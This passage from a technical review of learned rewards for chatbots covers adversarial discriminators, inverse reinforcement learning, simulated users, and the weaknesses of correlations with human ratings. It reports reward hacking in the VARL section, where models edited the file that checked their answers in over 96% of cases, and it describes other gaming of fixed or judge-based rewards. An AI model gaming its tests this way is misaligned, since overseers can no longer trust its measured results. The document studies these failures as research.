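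Rojas-Barahona (2021), in *Is the User Enjoying the Conversation?*, ran an experiment similar to the history experiment, but with human labels. Annotators had rated the quality of the interaction from 1 to 5 at every system turn in 400 calls to an automated bus information line in Pittsburgh. A GRU network did best with up to 100 turns of context, although the average call had only 65, and its rank correlation with the ratings was 0.83. This is better evidence for long histories than the 2018 result, because no formula made the labels depend on the length of the window. But the calls were full of misunderstandings and repetitions, and a rating late in such a call probably reflects what went wrong earlier. Earlier turns may matter less in friendly chat. A transformer tested on the same calls gained nothing from a longer context, with a rank correlation of 0.67 at both 1,000 and 2,000 tokens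 (words or pieces of words).

Large language models can take in far longer texts but don't necessarily judge them well. In *LongRM*, Tang, Ji and colleagues (2025) had four models choose the better of two answers to questions about a text. Most did well when the text was under 1,000 tokens, and one was nearly always right on questions about a single document. At 4,000 tokens all four fell below 50%, the score for guessing. Some of their verdicts took no account of the text, and others contradicted the model's own explanation. The researchers then took short texts with reliable verdicts, padded them to great length with irrelevant passages, and trained models on these and on examples of consistent and inconsistent explanations. This raised one small model's average on their benchmark from 31.3 to 43.9, not far above the 37.5 expected from random choice.

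This matters for assistants that talk to the same person for months, but would not affect a judge of Persona-Chat, where a conversation averages 166 words. In *MemoryRewardBench*, Tang, Ji and colleagues (2026) gave 13 language models long texts with two sets of running notes on each, and asked which notes were better. Dialogue was the hardest material. The best model, Claude Opus 4.5, chose correctly 68.25% of the time, against 50% for guessing. With texts longer than 32,000 tokens, most of the models examined became inconsistent when the two sets of notes were swapped. Newer generations consistently did better than older ones, so current models probably score higher.

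Writing a good reply may take less history than scoring a whole conversation. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026) reports that, in real multi-turn conversations, language models often replied about as well with a reduced history as with the full one. Many follow-up requests contained all the necessary instructions. In mathematics, removing the model's earlier answers sometimes improved the next one, perhaps because a premature answer had interfered with it. These results are evidence against always conditioning chatbots on the full conversation.

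Processing full histories also takes a lot of computation. *Context-Driven Incremental Compression for Multi-Turn Dialogue Generation* (2026) calculates that if a transformer reprocesses the entire history at every turn, the total computation spent comparing tokens with one another grows with the cube of the number of turns, so doubling the length of a conversation multiplies it by eight. A short description can replace some of the transcript. Crowd workers in *Context Does Matter* agreed more about relevance and usefulness when they had an automatically generated statement of what the user needed instead of the whole dialogue. In the 2026 benchmark, Tang and colleagues found that language models also judged notes on a dialogue more accurately when each note had a short tag describing its subject.

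## Training a classifier to tell human replies from machine replies

In 2017, Li and colleagues trained a classifier, or *discriminator*, to tell a chatbot's replies from human ones, and used its score as the chatbot's reward. They kept training both models, so the reward changed as the chatbot did.

### The training loop

The chatbot, or *generator*, is a neural network that reads the last two utterances and writes a reply word by word. The discriminator reads the same utterances followed by a reply, and outputs the probability that a person wrote that reply. Li and colleagues first trained the generator to predict the next line in a large collection of film subtitles, and trained the discriminator on some of the generator's output. They then repeated two steps:

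1. Update the discriminator five times. Each time, take a real exchange, have the generator write its own reply to the same history, and train the discriminator to label the real reply as human and the generated one as machine.
2. Update the generator once. It writes a reply, the discriminator scores it, and the generator's weights shift to make that reply more probable if the score was better than expected and less probable if it was worse.

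The generator's update needs reinforcement learning because words are discrete. An image generator can change a pixel slightly and raise the discriminator's score slightly, but no word is slightly different from "movie". Li and colleagues therefore used a policy gradient. For a history x and a reply y with words y₁, y₂, …, the weights move in the direction

∇J ≈ [Q(x, y) − b(x)] ∇ Σ log p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁),

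where Q is the discriminator's probability that the reply is human, p is the generator's probability for each word, and b is the score that another network expects for this history. If b is 0.3 and the reply scores 0.1, the bracket is −0.2 and every word in the reply becomes less probable. If the reply scores 0.6, the bracket is 0.3 and every word becomes more probable.

Treating every word alike is crude. In an example from the paper, someone asks the generator's name and it answers "I don't know". The formula penalises all three words, although "I" would also have been a fine start for "I am John". A variant called REGS (reward for every generation step) gives each word its own bracket:

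∇J ≈ Σ [Q(x, Yₜ) − b(x, Yₜ)] ∇ log p(yₜ | x, Yₜ₋₁),

where Yₜ is the first t words of the reply. To score an unfinished reply, the program has the generator complete it five times and averages the discriminator's scores for the results. A 20-word reply needs 100 completions, so a batch of 128 examples took about a minute on one graphics processor. Li and colleagues also tried training the discriminator on fragments of replies, which was much faster but made it less accurate.

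Ludwig (2017), in *End-to-end Adversarial Learning for Generative Conversational Agents*, avoided the policy gradient. His discriminator also evaluates one word at a time, but its input is the generator's whole list of word probabilities instead of the chosen word. Probabilities can change by small amounts, so ordinary training methods can pass the discriminator's error back to the generator.

### Why the generator still needs real replies

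When Li and colleagues trained the generator on the discriminator's score alone, it broke down within a few hours. Its perplexity, which increases as a model gives real replies lower probability, rose sharply. They explain that the generator learns about human replies only indirectly, through the scores of its own. If it gets worse for a while, the discriminator learns to reject everything it writes. Every reply then gets a low score, which gives the generator no information about what a good reply would look like, and it is very unlikely to produce one by chance.

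They solved this by also training the generator on the real reply at every update. This is equivalent to giving the human reply a reward of 1, and it is the same next-line prediction the generator started with. Ludwig also alternates the two kinds of training. The resulting chatbots therefore learn partly from a reward and partly by copying transcripts.

Li and colleagues asked crowd workers to compare the adversarial chatbot with an earlier system that chose among candidate replies by how well the reply and the context predicted each other. Three judges rated each of 200 items. The adversarial chatbot won 62% of comparisons and lost 18% on single replies, and won 72% and lost 10% on three-turn conversations between two copies of the same chatbot. Training with the hand-written reward from 2016 had worked about as well for conversations but had barely improved single replies.

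These results do not isolate the discriminator's contribution, because Li and colleagues also removed short replies from the training data, reduced the influence of generic ones and penalised repeated words. It is unclear whether the system used for comparison had the same changes. A separately trained classifier still recognised about 90% of the chatbot's replies as machine-written. Adversarial training brought no clear benefit in preliminary experiments on machine translation. Li and colleagues suspect that it helps most where many different outputs are acceptable, as in conversation.

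### What the score measures

What a perfect discriminator would output follows from a short calculation. For a given history, let h be the probability that a person gives a certain reply and m the probability that the generator gives it. The discriminator trains on equal numbers of human and machine replies. If it outputs D for this reply, the reply contributes

h log D + m log(1 − D)

to the quantity that training maximises. The derivative, h/D − m/(1 − D), is zero when

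D = h / (h + m).

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026) give this derivation in *Right in the Right Way* and credit the result to the 2014 paper that introduced generative adversarial networks.

Suppose the line about the horror film has only three possible replies. The table gives invented probabilities of each reply from people and from a generator, and then the perfect discriminator's score in three situations.

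| Reply | People | Generator | Score now | Score if the generator only ever says "i'd rather read" | Score if the generator matches people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "which one?" | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.71 | 1 | 0.5 |
| "i'd rather read" | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.80 | 0.29 | 0.5 |
| "i don't know" | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.13 | 1 | 0.5 |

At first, "i'd rather read" has the highest score. People say "which one?" more often, but the generator underproduces "i'd rather read" more, relative to how often people say it. If the discriminator stopped training at this point, the generator could score 0.80 every time by always giving that reply. Once the discriminator trains on this new behaviour, the score for "i'd rather read" drops to 0.29 and the score for "i don't know" rises to 1, because now only people say it. These scores change even though the replies are no better or worse than before. When the generator matches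 people exactly, every reply scores 0.5, including the dull "i don't know", so the reward no longer favours one reply over another.

The generator's average reward under a perfect discriminator is

½ − ¼ Σ (h − m)² / (h + m),

summed over all replies. In the example it is 0.31 now and reaches its maximum of 0.5 when the generator matches people. The average therefore measures how far one particular generator is from human behaviour. A single reply's score has no meaning apart from that generator, so a developer cannot keep the final discriminator as a general scale of quality. An insult that people use once in 10,000 replies and the generator once in 100,000 would score 0.91.

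### Inferring the speakers' reward

Inverse reinforcement learning starts from behaviour and looks for a reward that would explain it. Takanobu, Zhu and Huang (2019), in *Guided Dialog Policy Learning*, applied it to conversations in which one person helps another to book hotels, restaurants and trains. They used a version that assumes people have a conversation τ with probability

p(τ) = e^R(τ) / Z,

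where R(τ) is the conversation's total reward and Z is the sum of e^R over all possible conversations. A conversation with a reward of 2 is then about 2.7 times as probable as one with a reward of 1. Fitting the reward means choosing R so that the recorded conversations become probable.

There are far too many possible conversations to calculate Z. The program instead has the current policy produce conversations, then raises R for the human ones and lowers it for the policy's own. This is almost the same procedure as training a discriminator, and the formula for D makes the link exact. A perfect discriminator's log-odds are

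log(D / (1 − D)) = log h − log m = R − log Z − log m.

Only the last term depends on the generator, and its value is known, so adding log m back leaves R plus a constant. In the example, "i'd rather read" has log-odds of 1.39 when its score is 0.80, and adding log 0.1 gives −0.92. After the generator's collapse, the log-odds are −0.92, and adding log 1 doesn't change them. The corrected score is the same in both cases, but it measures how often people say something rather than how good it is. Many other rewards could also explain the same conversations.

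Takanobu and colleagues trained on MultiWOZ, a dataset of 10,483 conversations. Their policy picks *dialogue acts*, such as informing the user that the food is Italian, rather than writing sentences. It chooses based on the last acts of both speakers, what the user seems to want and how many database entries match. A network f(s, a) scores each act a in state s, and the policy's reward is f(s, a) − log π(a | s), where π is the policy's own probability of choosing that act. The −log π term gives rarely chosen acts a higher reward, which keeps the policy from always choosing the same act in a given state.

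The policy practised with a rule-based simulated user. Kwan and colleagues describe this type of simulator as starting with a random goal and working through a stack of things to tell the system or ask it. The hand-written reward used for comparison gave 80 for success, −40 for failure and −1 per turn, with success checked against the simulated user's actual goal. The learned reward had no access to that goal. A conversation counted as successful if the system supplied all the requested information and booked something that met every constraint.

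| Reward | Success, rule-based user | Success, neural user |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-written | 59.1% | 18.3% |
| Earlier discriminator that scores whole conversations | 61.2% | 16.4% |
| Learned reward, all paid at the end | 76.4% | |
| Learned reward, paid at every turn | 86.5% | 19.7% |

The same training algorithm was used with the hand-written reward and the full learned reward, so the 27-point gap comes from the reward. Giving the reward at every turn accounts for about ten of those points. The human conversations in the test set succeeded 75% of the time, probably because the people playing users forgot to request some of the things in their instructions. A simulated user doesn't forget, so the policy's higher success rate does not show that it serves users better than people do.

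With a neural network as the simulated user, every method fell below 20% and the learned reward's advantage nearly disappeared. Takanobu and colleagues attribute this to the simulator, which often gave unreasonable responses, but the large gain was still found with only one simulated user, a rule-based one. Crowd workers compared 100 pairs of conversations on task success, preferring the policy trained with the learned reward in 59 cases and the one trained with the hand-written reward in 10. Those conversations were also with the rule-based user.

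These tasks have a checkable outcome, so Takanobu and colleagues could compare the learned reward with success. The total reward per conversation averaged 11.2 over 865 successful conversations and −71.6 over 135 failed ones, although the network was never trained on success labels. Length may explain part of this difference, since long conversations mostly failed and penalties add up over turns. Still, the result suggests that resemblance to people can serve as a proxy for quality when the people in the transcripts were competently pursuing the goal that matters.

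### Adding a correctness check

According to Gul, Laban and colleagues (2026) in *Towards User Simulators That Stay on Task and Still Sound Natural*, adversarial training largely fell out of use after large language models arrived. It returned in 2026 as one part of a larger reward.

In July, Damani and colleagues introduced VARL, which multiplies a discriminator's score by the result of a correctness check:

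reward = (1 if the answer passes, otherwise 0) × D.

A wrong answer receives no reward however human it looks, so the discriminator's score matters only for answers that pass the correctness check. The discriminator's machine examples include only those answers, because training on wrong ones would teach it to recognise obvious errors instead of differences in style.

To prevent the kind of collapse that Li and colleagues had seen, they also trained the discriminator on a mixture of recent and older answers, and stopped updating it whenever its accuracy on the latest batch reached 80%, so that it would not get too far ahead of the generator. Training was still unstable at times.

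None of the three tasks was dialogue. The first was repairing faulty programs. A model trained on correctness alone produced programs that passed their tests, but it often rewrote them from scratch. VARL raised accuracy from 50% to 65% while keeping edits about as small as those of human programmers. Training on the discriminator's score alone also kept edits small but did not improve accuracy. This matters for chat, which has no correctness check, because a discriminator seems to learn visible habits more easily than whether a reply serves its purpose.

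For story writing, the check was whether a language model judged a generated story better than a human one. VARL raised the share of generated stories judged better from 2% to 22%. Training on this judgement alone raised it slightly more, but more than half of the resulting stories had an ominous tone, compared with 10% of human stories. A discriminator discourages such patterns because the generator's score falls when it does anything much more often than people do.

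The developer has to decide which differences between human and machine text the classifier should use. When Damani and colleagues gave their discriminator whole stories, it relied heavily on length, and the generator's stories swung between long and short. Training became steadier when they gave the discriminator summaries of plot, style and tone instead.

In the third task, models solved arithmetic puzzles but could cheat by editing the file that tested their answers. With correctness as the only reward, models cheated in over 96% of cases, even with a penalty for drifting from their starting point. VARL reduced this to 1% and raised true accuracy from 20% to 60%. The example answers came from another language model, which cheated in 10% of them. Cheating briefly increased during VARL training. Damani and colleagues suggest that once cheating became common, the discriminator learned to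 associate it with the generator, which removed the advantage of cheating.

### Simulated users with a pass mark

In October 2026, Gul and colleagues used a discriminator to train simulated users, which developers need for testing chatbots. The purpose of a simulated user is to resemble a person, so a human-likeness reward suits it better than it suits most chatbots. The transcripts came from WildChat, a collection of conversations between people and AI assistants.

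The discriminator reads only the user's side of a conversation and the task the user is meant to pursue. The naturalness reward is 1 if the discriminator gives a probability above 0.5 that the user is real, and 0 otherwise. With a perfect discriminator, a conversation earns the reward if people are more likely than the simulator to produce it. A probability of 0.51 earns the same reward as 0.99, so the simulator gains nothing by pushing an already convincing conversation to an extreme. Other rewards cover how much of the task the user communicates and whether the conversation ends at the right time. The total reward is 0 if the conversation fails a basic quality check.

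The discriminator is retrained every 25 steps. In an early experiment with a fixed discriminator, the simulator maximised its naturalness reward within 75 steps by writing much longer messages over fewer turns.

Gul and colleagues tested naturalness with three other classifiers: one trained on the simulator being tested, one trained on all the simulators in the study, and Pangram, a commercial detector of AI text. A conversation passed if at least one classifier gave it a score of 0.5 or more. To count as "valid", a conversation also had to communicate at least 80% of the task, pass the quality check and end properly. The simulators in the table all started from the same model, which was trained to imitate real users.

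| Training | Passed as natural | Average score, specific classifier | Average score, Pangram | Valid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 68.2% | 25.3 | 50.7 | 27.8% |
| Plus rewards, discriminator retrained | 71.8% | 9.4 | 59.2 | 46.2% |
| Plus rewards, discriminator fixed | 11.3% | 0.8 | 10.1 | 7.8% |
| Plus rewards, no naturalness reward | 42.0% | 6.6 | 34.4 | 20.7% |
| Real users | 100% | 96.4 | 85.1 | 80.2% |

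Gul and colleagues conclude that their method improved the simulator's performance on the task without sacrificing naturalness. The pass rate supports this, but only because a conversation has to fool just one classifier, and Pangram became easier to fool. Training on the rewards made the simulator easier to recognise for classifiers trained on its output. The score from the specific classifier fell from 25.3 to 9.4, and the score from the classifier trained on all simulators fell from 50.7 to 36.1. The retrained discriminator did help, since the simulator would have become even easier to recognise without a naturalness reward, but the fixed discriminator was worse than no naturalness reward.

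### Rewarding the likelihood of the real reply

A transcript can also supply a reward without a classifier. *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* (Gandhi, Bhatia and Goodman, 2026) uses the log-probability that the model gives to what the person actually said next, log p(y | x). For a model that replies directly, maximising this reward is ordinary training on transcripts, which is also what fixed the collapse of Li's generator.

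It becomes a reinforcement-learning problem when the model first writes out some reasoning z. The probability of the real reply is then an average over all the reasoning the model might have written, which is impractical to compute. Gandhi and colleagues instead maximised a lower bound:

log p(y | x) ≥ average of log p(y | x, z) over sampled z.

Suppose the model is equally likely to write either of two pieces of reasoning, and the real reply has a probability of 0.4 after the first and 0.1 after the second. The left side is log 0.25 = −1.39, and the right side is (log 0.4 + log 0.1)/2 = −1.61. Raising the right side raises a lower bound on the true value. Each update makes the real reply more probable given the reasoning, and makes a piece of reasoning more probable if it predicted the reply better than the average of 16 samples.

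The researchers trained a model with 3 billion parameters on DailyDialog. Two annotators then compared its replies with the real ones for 100 conversations, without knowing which was which. A win rate of 50% would mean they had no overall preference. The log-probabilities in the table are presumably averages per token, since they seem too high for whole sentences.

| Training | Log-probability of real replies | Win rate against real replies |
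|---|---|---|
| None | −3.56 | 36.5% |
| Likelihood, no reasoning | −1.72 | 47.25% |
| Likelihood, with reasoning | −1.24 | 49.75% |
| Language-model judge, no reasoning | −4.4 | 0% |
| Language-model judge, with reasoning | −10.2 | 0% |

The judge scored each generated reply on how closely it matched the real one in meaning and whether it included all the same information. Its scores rose throughout training while the replies turned into long, over-polite speeches. The likelihood reward avoids this because it never scores the model's own replies. Reasoning clearly improves the log-probabilities, but a 2.5-point difference in win rate over 100 conversations is too small to mean much. *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards* (2026) later used the likelihood reward as a baseline.

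Gandhi and colleagues did not test a discriminator, so their results do not show which of the two works better. In theory both have the same optimum, a generator that matches people. In the three-reply example, such a generator raises the average log-probability of people's replies from the original generator's −1.76 to the maximum, −0.94, and also maximizes the discriminator's average reward. It would still say "i don't know" a tenth of the time.

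The two rewards differ before the generator reaches that point. A generator that always says "i'd rather read" gives the other two replies a probability of zero, so its average log-probability is minus infinity. A discriminator that is no longer being trained would give it 0.80 every time. The likelihood therefore penalises a model heavily for leaving out things that people say, and it needs no retraining as the model changes. But it counts only the reply in the transcript. If the person said "which one?", the model gains nothing for producing "was it any good?", whereas a discriminator can score that reply as something a person might well have said.

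## Checking the predicted reward against test labels, known answers and human ratings

Before training a chatbot on a learned reward, developers can compare the reward's scores with synthetic labels on new conversations, test it on cases where they already know the right result, or compare its scores with people's ratings. Only the ratings bear directly on quality, and even a very high correlation with them may be weak evidence that the reward can distinguish a good reply from a slightly better one.

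### Labels made by the same rule

Cuayáhuitl and colleagues tested their 2018 predictor on conversations outside its training data, but they still used the T − 2n rule to label them. The correlation of about 0.8 shows that the predictor had learned to detect random replies in general and had not just memorised examples, but it cannot show that the rule is good. If the rule had given −1 to every human reply and +1 to every random one, in both training and test data, the correlation would have been just as high, and the predictor would have scored random replies above human ones.

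The 2018 paper says it is unclear whether Li's hand-written formulas or Li's discriminator produce rewards that correlate with human judgement. At that point, it was also unclear whether the paper's own predictor did. *Building A User-Centric and Content-Driven Socialbot* (2020) similarly criticises two hand-crafted rewards for chat, including Li's, because their designers had not compared them with human ratings.

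A model can do well on synthetic labels and still agree only weakly with human ratings. Sai and colleagues' model, DEB, reached 92.7% accuracy on wrong replies that share words with the conversation. *A Comprehensive Assessment of Dialog Evaluation Metrics* (Yeh, Eskenazi and Mehri, 2021) compared 23 automatic measures of dialogue quality with human ratings on ten datasets. DEB was among the four best at judging single replies, yet its Pearson correlation with the ratings ranged across datasets from 0.58 down to 0.18, which leaves 97% of the variation in ratings unexplained.

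### Cases with a known answer

Li and colleagues (2017) also trained a separate classifier to evaluate finished chatbots. They defined *adversarial success* as the classifier's error rate when it tries to tell a chatbot's replies from human ones. A chatbot that is indistinguishable from people would score 0.5, but so would any chatbot if the classifier were only guessing.

The researchers tested how far they could trust the classifier by setting up four scenarios in which they knew what a perfect classifier would do.

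| Examples labelled "human" | Examples labelled "machine" | Correct error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Human dialogues | Human dialogues | 0.5 |
| Machine dialogues | Machine dialogues | 0.5 |
| Human dialogues | Random utterances | 0 |
| Human dialogues | Human dialogues with each reply replaced by the utterance after it | 0 |

The *evaluator reliability error* is the average distance between the classifier's error rates e₁ to e₄ and the correct ones:

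(|e₁ − 0.5| + |e₂ − 0.5| + e₃ + e₄) / 4.

A classifier that used only the words in the dialogue scored 0.232. A neural network that joined the representations of the individual sentences scored 0.209, and one that read the utterances in sequence scored 0.193. Combining the second network's representation with the words and with probabilities from a language model gave the best, and lowest, score of 0.152.

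A classifier that guesses at random has a reliability error of only 0.25, because it is right in the first two scenarios and off by 0.5 in the other two, so the word-based classifier was barely better than chance. Almost any classifier does well in the first two scenarios, since both sets of examples come from the same source and it will be wrong about half the time on new ones. If those scenarios add nothing to the total, the average error in the last two is twice the reliability error, which is 46% for the word-based classifier, 39% for the network that reads in sequence and 30% for the best combination. Li and colleagues used the sequential network for the rest of their experiments because it could learn everything in a single training process.

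Some of these errors may come from the labels, because the next utterance in the last scenario is sometimes a good reply, as in the horror-film chat. The error rate against random utterances alone would be easier to interpret than the average.

Li and colleagues then found a chatbot that did well on adversarial success for a bad reason. A language model can write a reply by taking the most likely word at each step, or by *sampling*, drawing each word at random according to its probability. Sampling greatly raised the error rate. So they added another check, in which a classifier tries to tell the chatbot's replies from random human ones. High accuracy is good here because it means the replies differ from random lines.

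| Chatbot | Adversarial success | Accuracy against random replies |
|---|---|---|
| Most likely word at each step | 0.049 | 0.945 |
| Sampling | 0.372 | 0.679 |
| Candidates reranked by how well they predict the context | 0.073 | 0.953 |
| Adversarial training, one score per reply | 0.080 | 0.945 |
| Adversarial training, one score per word | 0.098 | 0.952 |

Sampling had by far the highest adversarial success, but its replies were sometimes incoherent, irrelevant or ungrammatical. It answered a remark about doctors testing someone called Sammy with "objects pick objects up objects objects objects objects". The problem is visible in the second column of the table, where the classifier could tell sampled replies from random ones only 68% of the time, against about 95% for the other methods.

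A chatbot that answers "I don't know" to everything would get a nearly perfect score on the second check, because its replies are very easy to tell from random human lines. But it would do badly on adversarial success, so the two figures have to be read together.

The size of a difference in adversarial success is a poor guide to how much better one system's text is than another's. Human judges clearly preferred the adversarially trained chatbot to a reranking system, although the best adversarial version in the table scored only 2.5 points higher. Sampling scored 32 points higher than always choosing the most likely word, but it produces worse text.

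Kannan and Vinyals (2017), in *Adversarial Evaluation of Dialogue Models*, examined what such a classifier responds to. They trained their generator in the same way as the model behind Smart Reply, the Gmail feature that suggests short answers to emails. The discriminator correctly distinguished the generator's replies from human ones 62.5% of the time. They then generated 100 replies to each of 100 emails and ranked them by the discriminator's score.

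The discriminator's scores rose strongly with reply length, even when the longer replies were incoherent. Generators of this kind are known to write replies that are too short, so length helps distinguish human replies from generated ones, but it is a poor guide to quality. Among replies of equal length, the discriminator scored less common wording higher, such as "Ya" over "Yes". Its ranking had almost no relation to the generator's probabilities, with an average rank correlation of −0.02. The higher scores for rarer wording reflected a real weakness of the generator, its reliance on stock phrases, but rarer wording is not necessarily better. Kannan and Vinyals had no evidence that a chatbot that fools the discriminator would get better ratings from people.

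Known answers can also test a model that scores replies directly. Sinha, Parthasarathi and colleagues (2020), in *Learning an Unreferenced Metric for Online Dialogue Evaluation*, trained a model called MAUDE on Persona-Chat to score real replies near 1 and bad ones near 0. Their bad replies included random human lines, random machine-written lines, and real replies with words shuffled, dropped or repeated. They then replaced real replies with other text and measured how far the score fell.

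| Replacement for the real reply | Ideal fall | Fall with MAUDE |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase of the real reply | 0 | 0.07 |
| Machine-written reply to the same conversation | 0 | 0.31 |
| Random human reply | 1 | 0.29 |
| Random machine-written reply | 1 | 0.59 |
| Real reply with words dropped | 1 | 0.30 |
| Real reply with words shuffled | 1 | 0.73 |
| Real reply with words repeated | 1 | 0.87 |

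MAUDE was much better at detecting broken sentences than irrelevant ones, although it was trained on both. Random human replies and random machine-written replies are equally unrelated to the conversation, yet MAUDE penalized the machine-written ones twice as much. The extra penalty must come from how they were written. MAUDE even penalized random human replies slightly less than a machine's attempts to answer the actual conversation. Those attempts may have been poor, but if this score were used as a reward, it would partly measure whether a human or a machine wrote the reply.

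Sinha and colleagues also averaged MAUDE's scores over each conversation and compared them with existing ratings of whole conversations between people and 28 versions of a chatbot. The mean rank correlation across eight qualities was 0.244, but it falls to 0.17 without inquisitiveness, which had a correlation of 0.728. Although MAUDE was trained to recognise human replies, its scores had a correlation of only 0.095 with ratings of how human the partner seemed.

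### The 2019 study with human judges

In their paper on ensembles, Cuayáhuitl and colleagues compared their reward with human ratings and found correlations of 0.90 to 0.91. These are the strongest figures in favour of rewards made from corrupted transcripts, so it matters how they were obtained.

The researchers took 100 conversations from the Persona-Chat test set and made five versions of each. Speaker A's lines were the same in every version, but a different agent chose speaker B's replies. All five agents chose from the same lists of candidates, and each list contained the real reply and random ones. One agent always chose the real reply and another chose at random. The other three were trained systems: an ensemble of 100 chatbots, a single chatbot and a network that had learned to predict the next line.

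Fifteen judges read all 500 conversations in random order and rated each one from 1 to 5 for fluency, engagement and consistency, giving 22,500 ratings in total. The researchers compared the average ratings with the rewards and concluded that the reward function is suitable for training open-ended chatbots.

It is unclear which rewards the researchers used. The main text refers to rewards "derived from our reward function", which would mean synthetic labels, but the caption under the plots refers to "predicted dialogue rewards", which would be the trained network's output. Only the network's output would test the predictor. The researchers added random noise to the horizontal axis to make the points easier to see, which is slight evidence that they used synthetic labels. Noise helps when many points share the same whole number, as rule-based rewards do, but a network's predictions would already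 be spread out.

The three correlations are also surprisingly similar. A random line from another conversation is usually fluent on its own, so one might expect random replies to harm consistency much more than fluency. The judges may have based all three ratings on a general impression of whether the conversation made sense. The fluency question also asked whether the dialogue was "naturally articulated as written by a human", which is close to what the reward is designed to measure.

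### How pooling produces a high correlation

The researchers calculated each correlation over conversations from all five agents together, including the one that was always human and the one that was always random. Pooling such different groups can produce a very high correlation even if the reward doesn't predict differences within any group.

Suppose half of the conversations have a reward of +8 and an average rating of 4.5, and the other half have a reward of −8 and an average rating of 1.5. Within each half, ratings vary with a standard deviation of 0.5. The overall average rating is 3, so the group averages lie 1.5 above and below it. The total variance of the ratings is 1.5² + 0.5² = 2.5, and the correlation is

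(8 × 1.5) / (8 × √2.5) = 0.95.

Every conversation in a group has the same reward here, so the reward cannot distinguish a good human conversation from a dull one. Even if rewards within each group vary with a standard deviation of 1, unrelated to the ratings, the pooled correlation is still 0.94, although the correlation within each group is 0.

The 2019 data had five groups rather than two, but one had a much higher average reward than the rest. On the full test set, the all-human agent averaged 7.78, while the other four averaged between −7.06 and −2.89. A large part of the reported correlation could therefore arise because the judges preferred real conversations to all the others.

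The paper does not report separate correlations for each agent's 100 conversations, which would settle the question. They would be most informative for the three trained agents, because the number of real replies these agents chose varied between conversations. If conversations with two or three more real replies got noticeably better ratings, the reward would contain the kind of information that training needs. The all-human group could not help test the rule-based reward, because in that group the reward equals the number of turns and so measures only length.

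The paper reports that the average ratings put the five agents in the same order as the automatic evaluation. This is weak evidence in favour of the reward, because the two extreme agents were almost certain to come first and last, and the other three would fall into the right order by chance one time in six.

Averaging the ratings of 15 judges raises the correlation further. Suppose the true quality of conversations has a standard deviation of 0.5 and each judge's rating has a random error with a standard deviation of 1. A predictor that matched the true quality exactly would have a correlation of 0.45 with one judge's ratings and 0.89 with the average of 15. *The statistical advantage of automatic NLG metrics at the system level* (2021) notes more generally that noise in human labels prevents even a perfect measure from reaching a correlation of 1.

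For these reasons, the 0.90 does not show that this reward is better than Serban and colleagues' scorer, which was trained on crowd workers' labels and had a correlation of 0.40. That scorer judged single replies, all written or selected by programs, with no all-human group to widen the range. Pooling may also have raised its 0.40, since the replies came from 22 programs of very different quality.

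### Replies, conversations and systems

Researchers calculate correlations with human ratings at three levels. A *turn-level* correlation compares scores and ratings for single replies, and a *dialogue-level* correlation compares them for whole conversations. For a *system-level* correlation, researchers average the scores and the ratings for each chatbot, then compare the averages.

The results can differ greatly. The table shows how RUBER, the measure that Tao and colleagues trained on random negatives, performed in the comparison by Yeh and colleagues. They tested the full version of RUBER, which also compares each reply with the one a person gave.

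| Dataset | Chatbots | Turn-level correlation | System-level correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| USR-TopicalChat | 5 | 0.247 | 0.876 |
| USR-PersonaChat | 4 | 0.131 | 0.997 |
| GRADE-ConvAI2 | 4 | −0.027 | −0.458 |
| GRADE-DailyDialog | 2 | −0.084 | −1.000 |
| GRADE-EmpatheticDialogue | 2 | −0.078 | 1.000 |
| DSTC6 | 11 | 0.114 | −0.074 |

With two chatbots, the system-level correlation has to be 1 or −1, because a straight line always passes through two points. A correlation across four or five chatbots is not much more informative. RUBER's is almost perfect on one set of four and negative on another. On the set with 11, it is close to zero.

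A measure can have a turn-level correlation of about 0.131 and a system-level correlation of about 0.997 even if it can't tell a better reply from a worse one by the same chatbot. For example, four chatbots could have average ratings of 2, 2.5, 3 and 3.5 and average scores of 0.20, 0.25, 0.30 and 0.35. If ratings and scores are unrelated within each chatbot, with standard deviations of 1 and 0.2, the turn-level correlation is 0.13. The system-level correlation approaches 1 as each chatbot's ratings and scores are averaged over more replies, because averaging removes the noise. These two figures therefore can't establish whether RUBER can distinguish between replies from the same chatbot.

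The largest test in the comparison had 2,200 conversations with 20 chatbots. The best measure, FlowScore, correlated at 0.147 with ratings of individual conversations and at 0.907 with the chatbots' average ratings. Averaging can also magnify errors. Another measure, GRADE, had correlations of −0.078 and −0.674 on the same data, so it tended to score the worse chatbots higher.

A few extreme systems can also dominate a correlation. *Tangled up in BLEU* (2020) tested measures of machine translation quality after removing systems that were far better or worse than the rest. For English–Kazakh, the correlation between human scores and BLEU, which counts word sequences shared by a translation and a reference, fell from 0.85 to 0.58. The all-human and all-random agents of 2019 are extreme by design. *Analyzing and Evaluating Correlation Measures in NLG Meta-Evaluation* (2024) cites a similar concern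 from translation research, that pooling all outputs or averaging by system may make comparisons between measures unfair. One alternative is to count how often a measure identifies the better of two systems, which an extreme system cannot inflate as much.

The level at which the reward should agree with human ratings depends on its use. A company choosing which of two chatbots to release needs system-level agreement. Reinforcement learning needs agreement on how replies to the same conversation compare, which is finer than the usual turn-level correlation. In Li's policy gradient, the program subtracts the expected score for the current conversation, so the chatbot learns only from score differences between replies to that conversation. A reward that gave high scores in cheerful conversations and low scores in sad ones, whatever the reply, might correlate with ratings at every level but would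 not help the chatbot learn which replies are better. The most relevant test is therefore to have people rate several replies to the same conversation and check whether the reward ranks them in the same order.

Yeh and colleagues also found that most measures do best on the datasets their developers first tested them on. GRADE had a turn-level correlation of 0.566 on one of its own datasets and 0.119 on conversations from Twitter. MAUDE reached 0.345 on replies from Persona-Chat, the dataset it was trained on, and 0.044 on TopicalChat, in which people discuss interesting facts. A high correlation on Persona-Chat is therefore weak evidence that a measure will work on other kinds of conversation.

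### Language models as judges

Large language models can score conversations without training on synthetic labels, and their scores often match human ratings better than those from older measures. Zhao and colleagues report that, on three dialogue datasets, most measures based on such models had correlations above 0.6 with human scores, while those that count shared words stayed below 0.4. *The illusion of a perfect metric* (2025) cites a broader comparison in which language-model judges also did better than older measures, but their correlations were low to moderate and varied a lot between methods. It adds that published figures are hard to compare because developers test their measures on different tasks, with different statistics and with human judgements of uneven quality.

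Agreement with human ratings also depends on whether the comparison is between systems or single answers. In *CUS-QA* (2025), a study of question answering, the correlation between one language model's verdicts and human verdicts across systems was above 0.95 in most conditions. For single answers, language-model judges reached correlations of about 0.6 to 0.8.

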